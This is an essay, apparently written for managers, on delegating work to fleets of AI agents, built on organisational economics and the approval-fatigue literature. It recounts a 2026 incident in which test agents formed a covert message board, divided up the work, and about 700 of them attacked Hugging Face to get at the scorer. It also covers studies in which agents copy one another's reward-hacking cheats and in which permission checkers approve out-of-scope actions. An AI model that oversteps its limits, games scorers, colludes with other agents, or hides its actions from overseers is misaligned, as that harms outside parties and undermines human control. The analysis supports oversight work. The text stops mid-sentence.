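*Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) reports the output that the sociologist Donald Roy recorded while operating a drill in an American machine shop for most of a year in 1944 and 1945. The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed 85 cents an hour. On easy jobs, colleagues warned Roy that the firm would cut the rate if he turned in more than $1.25 worth of work an hour. Roy called holding output to this limit quota restriction. On jobs with poor rates, the operators worked slowly and took the guaranteed pay, which he called goldbricking. Roy reached his target on jobs that made up about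 half of his piecework hours.

Suppose two jobs both pay 5 cents a piece. On the easy one, Roy can drill 40 pieces an hour and earn $2. The quota limits him to $10 for an eight-hour day, which is 200 pieces, so he finishes in five hours and wastes three. On the hard job he can drill only 18 pieces an hour, worth 90 cents. Working at full speed would earn him 5 cents an hour more than the guaranteed 85 cents, so he takes it easy.

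Goldbricking would make sense for a man working alone, but quota restriction requires a group. An operator who exceeds the quota keeps the extra pay, but any resulting cut in the rate hurts everyone who does that job. Each man therefore has a reason to exceed the quota and to stop others from doing so. Tom Lupton, who worked in two factories in 1955 and 1956, thought earlier researchers had been too ready to treat management's goals as sacrosanct, according to Talking About Organizations. For the operators, a quota protects their pay rate.

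A group can maintain its own rule if its members can communicate, have a common interest, remember the rule and who broke it, and punish offenders. Agents that share a file or message board can communicate and remember. Whether they have a common interest depends on their tasks and training.

### The agents that found each other

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

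On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to some of its systems. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

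METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
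| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The agents could already produce the right answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. Like the wiremen, they had organised against a threat none of them had seen carried out.

METR did not inspect these classifications closely. Much of its analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was often unreliable and was also one of the models involved in the attack.

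### Division of labour and sacrifice

An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] took over notes from an earlier agent with the same task and divided the work into projects. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random, and 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

The agents developed rules for sharing equipment, with labels such as HOLD, VETO and "owner". When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped it. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied.

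Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for volunteers who had little computing budget left or whose runs already seemed spoiled. The agent KAM1196A promised to take part in one experiment and then tried to delay it. Another agent replied that KAM1196A had nothing left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A appears to have gone ahead, reasoning that "continuity and fairness says go". Another agent agreed to end its run although it had a very large budget left. But one agent abandoned its own experiment because it put the risk to its task at more than 10%.

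Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed passwords, while others saw no way to reach a person or took their concerns to the board.

The group had most of what the wiremen had, though METR's account gives little sign of regular punishment.

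| What a group norm needs | Wiremen | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Working in one room | The message board |
| Common interest | Protecting pay and jobs | Passing tasks that seemed impossible |
| Memory | Men who know the rule and teach it | Messages that outlast the run of the agent that wrote them |
| Punishment | Mockery and binging | Pressure on reluctant volunteers |

METR also saw no agents try to benefit from the board while leaving the shared work to others. Groups of people usually need some threat of punishment to prevent this, but these agents contributed without one.

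collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a similar incident, in which agents used public websites to share answers in about 18,000 posts. It concludes that the agents probably belonged to a separate group.

### Resistance, a shared goal or copying

There is little evidence that the agents were resisting control. They spent days trying to pass tests they could have abandoned, whereas resentful agents might have worked less or complained about their supervisors. They did get around OpenAI's restrictions, but mainly because the restrictions kept them from passing. They also aimed their deception at the automated scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people.

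A joint effort to score well explains much more. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident. Of 35 agents that lacked a key they needed, 11 asked for it on a shared board, and all 35 read other agents' posts.

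*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested when agents communicate without being told to. Five copies of the same model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after trying a limited number of inputs. They had a message board, but their instructions did not mention other agents. Models that used the board posted more when the copies had more functions in common, and least when each copy could try the most inputs. This suggests the agents were trying to do well at the task, because other agents' findings are most useful when they are relevant and hard to get alone.

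The sacrifices are harder to explain, since an agent that cared only about its own score would not end its run for others. Many volunteers gave up little because they already expected to fail, but that doesn't explain the agent with a large budget. Training probably contributed. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. Similarly, in another reproduction of the incident, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents asked each other for help much more often after being told in their instructions that they had been trained to collaborate.

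The conduct spread as agents copied one another. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board around the time of the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The best evidence on whether agents copy each other's cheating comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Agents worked on programming problems that, like those in *ImpossibleBench*, included a faulty test they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

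Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed how it was described in the record. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Approval therefore increased copying, but most agents copied the cheat without it, perhaps because they could still see in the record that the method worked. In networks of 256 agents, with no approval shown, 44% of agents cheated if they could see the work of an agent that had cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so they had not formed a lasting norm of cheating.

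Models differed greatly. The OpenAI model used in most of the experiments readily copied cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The evidence suggests that the group formed because agents were working together to score well, and that so many joined the attack mainly because they copied others. When the first agent asked for help, it had a task it couldn't complete and no post to copy.

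### Whether supervision would have mattered

Looser supervision would probably not have prevented the attack. The agents already had a goal, a rule about method and large budgets, and nobody was approving their steps. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to end up on the board. A legitimate way to report an impossible task might have helped more, if the agents had believed the report would count as a success.

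Tighter supervision could have helped if it had included the power to stop the agents. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

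OpenAI also reports that the instructions and surrounding software in its customer version can cut agents' attempts to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. Both figures are the company's own, and the second comes from preliminary experiments. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much its wording contributed.

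A person approving each agent's steps separately could still have missed the group, because a request for help looks harmless in a single transcript. Only someone comparing several agents' transcripts would see dozens of agents answering it. Supervisors of a fleet therefore have to watch what agents send each other as well as what each one does.

Banning communication would sacrifice its benefits. In the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, the average score of Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.63 without a board to 0.94 with one (maximum 1). A ban may also miss channels that nobody recognized as such. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents based on GPT-6 Astra found each other's material in a shared store in 50 of 50 runs. After the researchers removed an instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", they did so in 1 of 50.

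The retailer could give its agents one shared file that staff can read, and delete bad shortcuts from it instead of just marking them as rejected. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from other agents worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no one objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

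### Copies that fail together

Unlike the wiremen, who had to communicate to settle on the same output, copies of a model can settle on the same action separately. METR found two agents that seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Agents also understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense. METR thinks this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. These are only anecdotes, but the agents' similarity could also lead them to make identical mistakes.

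To tell a group norm from a shared fault, the retailer could run some agents without access to the others' messages and notes. If those agents stop making the mistake, they were probably picking it up from the others; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the model or its instructions.

Suppose each of the retailer's 200 agents has a 1% chance of misreading the refund rule on a given day. An agent that misreads it overpays by $50 on each of the 16 refunds it issues in eight hours, which costs $800. The agents might make this mistake independently, or all make it on the same day because they are copies.

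| | 200 independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any agent is wrong on a given day | 87% | 1% |
| Average number of agents wrong per day | 2 | 2 |
| Average loss per day | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Loss on the worst day in a hundred | About $4,800 | $160,000 |

If errors are independent, the firm loses a little on most days and can budget for it, but if the copies share an error, it typically sees months of perfect work and then loses $160,000 in a day. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a fleet of copies than for 200 different clerks.

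Real copies will usually fall somewhere between these extremes, because they see different customers and their output varies partly by chance. If *n* agents each have a probability *p* of being wrong, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the standard deviation of the number wrong is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

For the retailer, this is 1.4 agents when the errors are independent and 19.9 when they are fully shared. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 6.4, so bad days can become much worse even if the agents aren't identical.

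Shared errors also weaken checks by other agents. If a second agent reviews every refund and errs independently of the first, both will misread the rule only once in 10,000 cases. But a copy of the first agent with the same misreading will approve every wrong refund. A different model or a human clerk would be a better reviewer, although two models trained on similar text may still share some mistakes.

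Once it starts, a shared error is easier to find and fix than independent errors. When independent errors make 1% of refunds wrong, an employee who reads 30 refunds has about a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes. But if all 200 agents misread the rule, any refund the employee reads will show the problem, and one correction to the shared instructions may fix it for every agent. If the employee catches it after the first hour, the firm loses $20,000 instead of $160,000.

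## What is gained by letting the worker decide

A worker often knows more about a case than the supervisor does, which is a reason to delegate even if nobody minds being controlled. Before one of the retailer's agents asks for a refund, it has read the customer's eleven messages and looked at a photograph of the broken kettle. The clerk who can approve or refuse the request sees only two lines and an amount, which is little to base a refusal on.

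### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. In their model, a boss and a worker look for a good project among several that seem identical at first. Each may or may not find out what the projects are worth, and some projects would do serious damage. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever the worker recommends, because her own guess could turn out worse. The worker then has real authority, although the boss keeps formal authority.

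This kind of rubber-stamping is sensible, and it becomes more common when the boss supervises many people or has to decide quickly. A high approval rate shows little about the quality of the proposals, because the model predicts frequent approval whenever reviewers know much less than the worker.

Aghion and Tirole argued that workers also search harder when nobody can overrule them. Suppose the best project is worth $100 to the boss, who has a 50% chance of learning the facts. The worker has an 80% chance of learning them if free to choose the project, but only a 30% chance if the boss can overrule the choice, because the boss may reject what the worker finds. If only one of them learns the facts, the other accepts that person's choice.

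| How the worker searches | Worth of the worker's favourite to the boss | Boss keeps authority | Boss delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less if the boss can overrule | $80 | $62 | $74 |
| Less if the boss can overrule | $50 | $57.50 | $50 |
| Equally hard either way | $80 | $82 | $74 |

If the worker's preferred option is worth $80 to the boss, delegating earns the boss $12 more than keeping control, because the worker searches harder. The boss does better to keep control if that option is worth only $50.

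The last row describes an AI agent more closely, since there is no good evidence that agents investigate less because somebody may overrule them. Authority then matters only when both sides know the facts and disagree. The boss gains an average of $8 (50% × 80% × $20) by keeping it.

The table leaves out the cost of the boss's time. If she delegated to the agent and stopped investigating, she would get $64 instead of $82, so her investigation is worth up to $18. Reading the whole file for a $35 refund could easily cost more than it saves. With agents, the case for delegation therefore depends much more on the reviewer's time and knowledge than on the worker's initiative.

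Aghion and Tirole concluded that firms do best when bosses have too many subordinates, because a busy boss can't interfere much and subordinates work harder as a result. That benefit disappears if subordinates work equally hard whether or not the boss interferes, so an overloaded overseer of agents loses control without gaining any extra effort.

They also distinguished this kind of interference from ordinary monitoring. When everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, more checking makes people behave better. Checking discourages initiative when the boss uses what she learns to replace the worker's choice with her own.

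### Delegating or asking for advice

If a boss who lacks the facts asks the worker for them before deciding, a worker with different aims may slant the answer. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that the boss should delegate the decision instead, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty.

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the standard case. The right decision, *x*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the boss chooses *a*, she loses (*a* − *x*)². The worker knows *x* but prefers *x* + *b*, where *b* is the worker's bias. At the retailer, *x* could be the right goodwill payment for a spoiled birthday, from $0 to $100. If an employee likes to pay $10 more than the firm would, the employee's bias is 0.1.

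- **Delegating.** The worker always chooses *x* + *b*, so the loss is *b*², or 0.01.
- **Deciding blind.** The boss does best to choose the middle, 0.5, and loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083.
- **Asking for advice.** If the boss believed exact figures, the worker would add 0.1 to each, so only vague advice is credible. The best she can get is "low" when *x* is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When *x* is exactly 0.3, the worker wants 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, so the worker gains nothing by misreporting. Her average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

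With *n* possible messages, the loss from advice is 1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3. The largest usable *n* is the largest whole number for which 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* < 1.

| Bias | Deciding blind | Best advice | Delegating | Delegating with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
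| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Delegating becomes worse than deciding without the worker's information once the bias *b* exceeds 1/√12, or about 0.29. When *b* is between 0.25 and 0.29, the worker's advice is uninformative, but the boss still does better by letting the worker decide than by deciding alone.

The last column shows the best arrangement in this case, which is to let the worker choose anything up to 1 − *b*. The cap hardly matters when the bias is small, but at a bias of 0.3 it makes delegation worthwhile, where delegation without a limit would do harm. The limit on the retailer's refunds works the same way.

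A boss can also let the worker propose projects while keeping the right to veto them, as when a manager approves refunds one at a time. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the boss worse off than full delegation unless their interests conflict extremely. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this, finding that the boss does better with a veto if it deters the worker from proposing poor projects he would otherwise carry out, and such projects are common enough.

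*Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) shows that a boss who can't hand over a decision may still gain by limiting her own choices. Many universities, for example, must either give a lecturer tenure or let them go. With fewer possible outcomes, the department advising the university has less to gain from exaggerating. When the department's bias is fairly large, limiting the choices can work better than full delegation.

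People may be more honest than these models assume, and the case for delegating weakens as advice becomes more honest. In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) ran a game in which both sides earned less from delegation than from communication, whether the advice was truthful or empty. The bosses almost always kept their authority, and the advisers told the truth. In real jobs, interests also coincide much of the time, and Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) built this into their experiment in *Communication versus (restricted) delegation*.

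### What an agent knows and how it is biased

Rauba and colleagues list three things that an AI agent has and its supervisor lacks: the material in its context, reasoning that the supervisor may not see, and weights that nobody can easily interpret. The material in the context matters most for a refund. A miner's feel for the rock is hard to put into words, but a log can record everything in the agent's context. The retailer's overseer could read all of it, but lacks the time.

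For an agent, *b* is any consistent gap between what it chooses and what the firm would choose given the same facts. For example, an agent whose training favoured pleasing the customer could pay $10 too much every time.

Dessein's argument depends on a worker who slants advice because the boss will correct for it. If an agent instead recommends what it would do itself, *x* + *b*, an overseer who knows that *b* is $10 can turn a recommendation of $60 into a payment of $50. The overseer loses nothing, which is better than delegating. If a developer trained agents on which recommendations people accepted, the agents might learn to inflate their recommendations, and Dessein's argument would then apply to them too.

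Usually, though, the overseer doesn't know *b*. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The expected loss from delegating is then 0.08, almost as bad as deciding blind. Squaring the average bias of 0.2 gives only 0.04, which is too low because the larger bias counts for much more when each bias is squared first.

If the overseer doesn't know the direction of the agent's bias, they can't correct for it by subtracting it, but giving the agent's recommendation only part of the weight can help. With a bias of 0.3 that could go either way, the best weight is 48%, with the rest on the middle option. A recommendation of $90 then becomes a payment of about $69, and the expected loss falls from 0.09 to 0.043.

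*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) develops a method for adjusting such a weight as evidence about the AI system comes in, using the system's record rather than its reported confidence. In Dixon's simulations, the method beat simpler rules when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was always poor, a simple rule that moved straight back to a trusted alternative did better. Dixon designed both the simulated conditions and the scoring, so the results don't show how much a real firm would gain.

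To estimate *b*, the retailer can have clerks decide 100 cases from the full record, without seeing the agent's choices, and then compare their answers with the agent's. It would need to repeat the comparison whenever it changed models. It should also use ordinary past cases, since an agent may choose differently when a case looks like a test.

### Buyers in Pakistan and projects in Nigeria

The best field evidence on giving officials discretion comes from *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021), a randomised experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought everyday supplies for government offices, and government accountants had to approve the purchases. The researchers gave one group of officers more freedom, partly by limiting the paperwork the accountants could demand. They offered a second group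 performance pay, gave a third group both, and changed nothing for the rest.

Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where the accountant tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect, except where the accountant did not cause delays. Autonomy therefore helped most where the person checking the work was causing much of the waste. The researchers could compare price and quality because the supplies were standard items. This would be much harder to do for a consultant's advice.

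In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) studied about 4,700 public projects run by 63 Nigerian civil service organisations. They combined a survey of management practices with independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project was complete. Completion rates were about 18% higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy. Rates were about 14% lower where the use of incentives and monitoring was greater by a similar amount.

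These are correlations, and organisations may give more freedom to officials who were already doing well. Rasul and Rogger suggest that monitoring did badly partly because officials had several tasks at once, which fits the multitask model of incentives. The Pakistani experiment is stronger evidence of causation, but it covers only one kind of work.

Neither result requires the official to take pride in being trusted. An officer who doesn't have to wait for a signature can buy when the price is good, and so could an agent.

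### Orders that state a purpose

Armies have long delegated by stated intent, which the US Army calls mission command. The practice grew out of Prussian and German methods in the nineteenth century, when a commander's orders could be out of date before they arrived. The commander states what the unit must achieve, why, and within what limits, and the officer on the spot chooses how. A captain ordered to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't cross the river may find that the enemy is heading for a ford two miles away. Because the captain knows the purpose of the order, the captain can move troops to the ford without asking.

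Under American military doctrine, delegation requires competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, which officers spend years training together to develop. The retailer can write down its purpose in a minute, but that alone doesn't give the agent these things. In Voroshilov's experiment with client emails, an agent that had a purpose but no written limits usually broke the rules under pressure.

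### Agent teams with and without a director

A firm also has to decide how agents in a team should direct each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared several arrangements using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the system joined their answers. In decentralised teams, agents debated. In centralised teams, one agent divided up the work and checked the results. The table shows average success rates for models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier.

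| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Centralised and decentralised teams were never more than about five points apart, and the task made a much bigger difference. Any team beat a single agent at financial analysis, because agents could research a company's filings, news and operations separately. In the planning game, each step depended on the one before, and teams used up their budget on messages about work that one agent could have finished in three steps.

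Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The extra-work measure also did not significantly predict success by itself once the researchers allowed for other features of the teams.

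Central checking did catch some kinds of mistake. Agents in independent teams left out facts they needed in 24% of cases, compared with 11% in decentralised teams and 8% in centralised ones.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple theory of why a checker helps. If four agents each have a 5% chance of ruining a shared result, and their errors are independent, the result fails 18.5% of the time. A central agent that catches three errors in four cuts this to 4.9%. The paper cites Google's figures next to its own bound, but the factor of 17.2 must measure something else, because in this theory four agents can fail at most four times as often as one. The benefit shrinks if the checker is a copy of the workers and shares their mistakes.

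In a further test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models within centralised teams. Strong workers under a weak director did better than weak workers under a strong one, whichever company's models the teams used. This supports putting the stronger models where the information is, though the evidence comes from only one kind of task.

The directing agents in these experiments had no special knowledge of what the user wanted, so the results are weak evidence about direction by a person. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, and newer models should pass that level more often.

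### Who sets the options

Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final approval. For example, an agent might write to a clerk, "Refund $85 or risk losing a loyal customer." The clerk chooses the refund without learning that a $35 replacement would have satisfied the customer.

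The agent can get its way without lying. Deimen and Szalay analyse a firm in which one division honestly reports its conclusions to another but doesn't report the observations behind them. The second division accepts the advice, so the first gets its way whichever of them has formal authority. The retailer can reduce this effect by having the software, instead of the agent, fill in the order value, the customer's own words and the standard list of remedies on each request.

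Some of the bias comes from the company that trained the model. Park tested GPT, Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow its developer's values. In business dilemmas, the training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. GPT and Claude were at least as rigid. The training also changed which groups, such as customers or shareholders, Llama put first.

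Better instructions may therefore remove only part of *b*, and a firm that switches models may get a different bias. But some rigidity is useful, because an agent that changes its recommendation for any good-sounding reason is also easier to talk out of a rule.

### Which gains carry over

Human workers often value autonomy for its own sake. Aghion and Tirole point out that an employer can therefore offer it in place of some pay, or use it to attract people who would otherwise refuse the job. Workers may also work harder on a decision that is credited to them or could earn them a promotion. Delegating to an AI agent brings no evident equivalent of these gains.

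The gains from knowledge and speed can carry over to AI agents, because they depend on who has the relevant facts and how long approval takes. The gains are largest when the facts needed for the decision appear during the run, the agent's bias is small or well measured, and a reviewer would need a long time to catch up. An example is choosing whether to offer a customer a refund, a replacement or an apology.

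The retailer can also keep some control after the agent has acted. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the worker starts a project without approval and the boss can stop it later, at a cost, so she steps in only when the loss would be large. This works better for ordering a replacement kettle, which staff can cancel before it ships, than for sending a payment to a new bank account.

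Sometimes a firm's staff have information that the agent lacks. An agent handling one complaint about a broken kettle can't see that forty other customers reported the same fault this week, unless someone gives it access to those reports. The decision to stop selling the kettle should stay with the staff who can see all the complaints.

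## How much a human supervisor can check, and what to check first

The retailer's staff can easily decide for themselves whether to stop selling a faulty kettle, because the question comes up once. Their agents make thousands of smaller decisions an hour, too many for anyone to read. Managers of people face the same limit, called span of control, which is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively.

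Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of span of control to AI agents, asking how many an expert can oversee without too much fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Research on human organisations offers no single number. The right span depends on the field, the goal, and how much reliability matters compared with cost.

### Seventeen hours of approvals in one hour

Suppose each of the retailer's agents sends 20 replies an hour, pays two refunds, corrects one account record, and takes seven other consequential actions, such as cancelling a delivery. That makes 30 actions per agent and 6,000 for the fleet. At ten seconds per approval, a person would need 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours, to review one hour of the fleet's work.

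If each agent takes *a* actions an hour that need approval, and each approval takes *s* seconds, one person can supervise 3,600/(*as*) agents.

| What a person approves | Actions per agent per hour | Seconds per approval | Agents per person | People needed for 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at a glance | 30 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Everything, with more care | 30 | 60 | 2 | 100 |
| Refunds and corrections | 3 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
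| Only the cases that agents pass on | 0.15 | 60 | 400 | 1, for half the time |

Ten seconds is long enough to compare a refund with the price of the order, but not to read eleven messages and look at a photograph. If agents work twice as fast, each person can supervise only half as many, because people don't read any faster.

### Approval fatigue

Someone who approves 360 requests an hour is unlikely to read the last one as carefully as the first. This decline in attention from approving many routine actions is called approval fatigue. Most of the evidence for it comes from programming agents, which often ask permission before they run commands or change files.

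Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

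Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That fits both trends, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. They let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the data can't show whether they were watching. Programmers can also test the finished code, so they can stop approving each step more safely than someone whose agent gives legal advice.

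In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. The company made automatic approval, or "auto mode", the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews risky actions instead of the user. A later version made auto mode the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

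A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks completely turned off. If staff can turn off approval requests, a firm that requires approval for everything may get less review than it expects.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests may be fine. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, and two reviewers each refuse 30.

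| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each request | 18 of 20 | 12 of 980 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 0.6 of 20 on average | 29.4 of 980 on average | 97% |

Two supervisors can have the same approval rate even if one catches 90% of the bad requests and the other catches 3%. Software, which doesn't get tired, can also approve nearly everything. OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer for Codex, its programming agent, approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it in the company's own work.

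Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, so they do pay attention to some requests. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just be a way of asking for changes. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* says that users tend to care more about the overall strategy than about single steps. The retailer could therefore have an employee approve one plan for all forty complaints about the same kettle, instead of forty separate refunds.

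To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, a firm has to give them some requests it knows are bad. The retailer could add a few fake refund requests to the queue each day, with payment disabled, and count how many the clerks refuse.

### People compared with automatic checkers

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid software testers in which one ordinary request, partway through each session, turned into a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is direct evidence of fatigue.

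In this experiment, adding a human check after auto mode would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands, raising the total from 937 to 943.

However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and it benefits when customers let its agents run longer. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. The published comparison also omits how many harmless commands auto mode blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the checker blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

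Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

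Automatic checkers did much worse in an independent test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded what three programming agents tried to do and what their checkers allowed. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In a typical case, an agent clearing out old files also tried to delete a colleague's files.

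The two results are compatible. Anthropic's test used commands that looked dangerous, whereas most of the actions in the second test looked ordinary and broke a limit that nobody had written down. The checker had no information showing that the user meant only their own files. A user would usually know this, which is a reason to keep asking people about the purpose and limits of a job even if software is better at spotting a dangerous command.

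People also do better when bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. The session was short and the descriptions were in plain language, so frequency may not be the only reason this figure is higher than the earlier 13.6%. But reviewers who rarely see a bad request have little reason to expect one, and planted requests could help with this too.

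### Rules that help and rules that coerce

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the missing limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. Checkers had wrongly approved between 67% and 92% of the 132 actions that broke an unwritten limit. With the added sentence, they wrongly approved between 8% and 26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so an ordinary manager's rules would probably work less well.

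Adler and Borys's distinction between coercive rules, which force effort out of people, and enabling rules, which help them master their tasks, explains how a rule can improve both safety and the work. They identified four features of enabling rules, and each has a practical use with agents:

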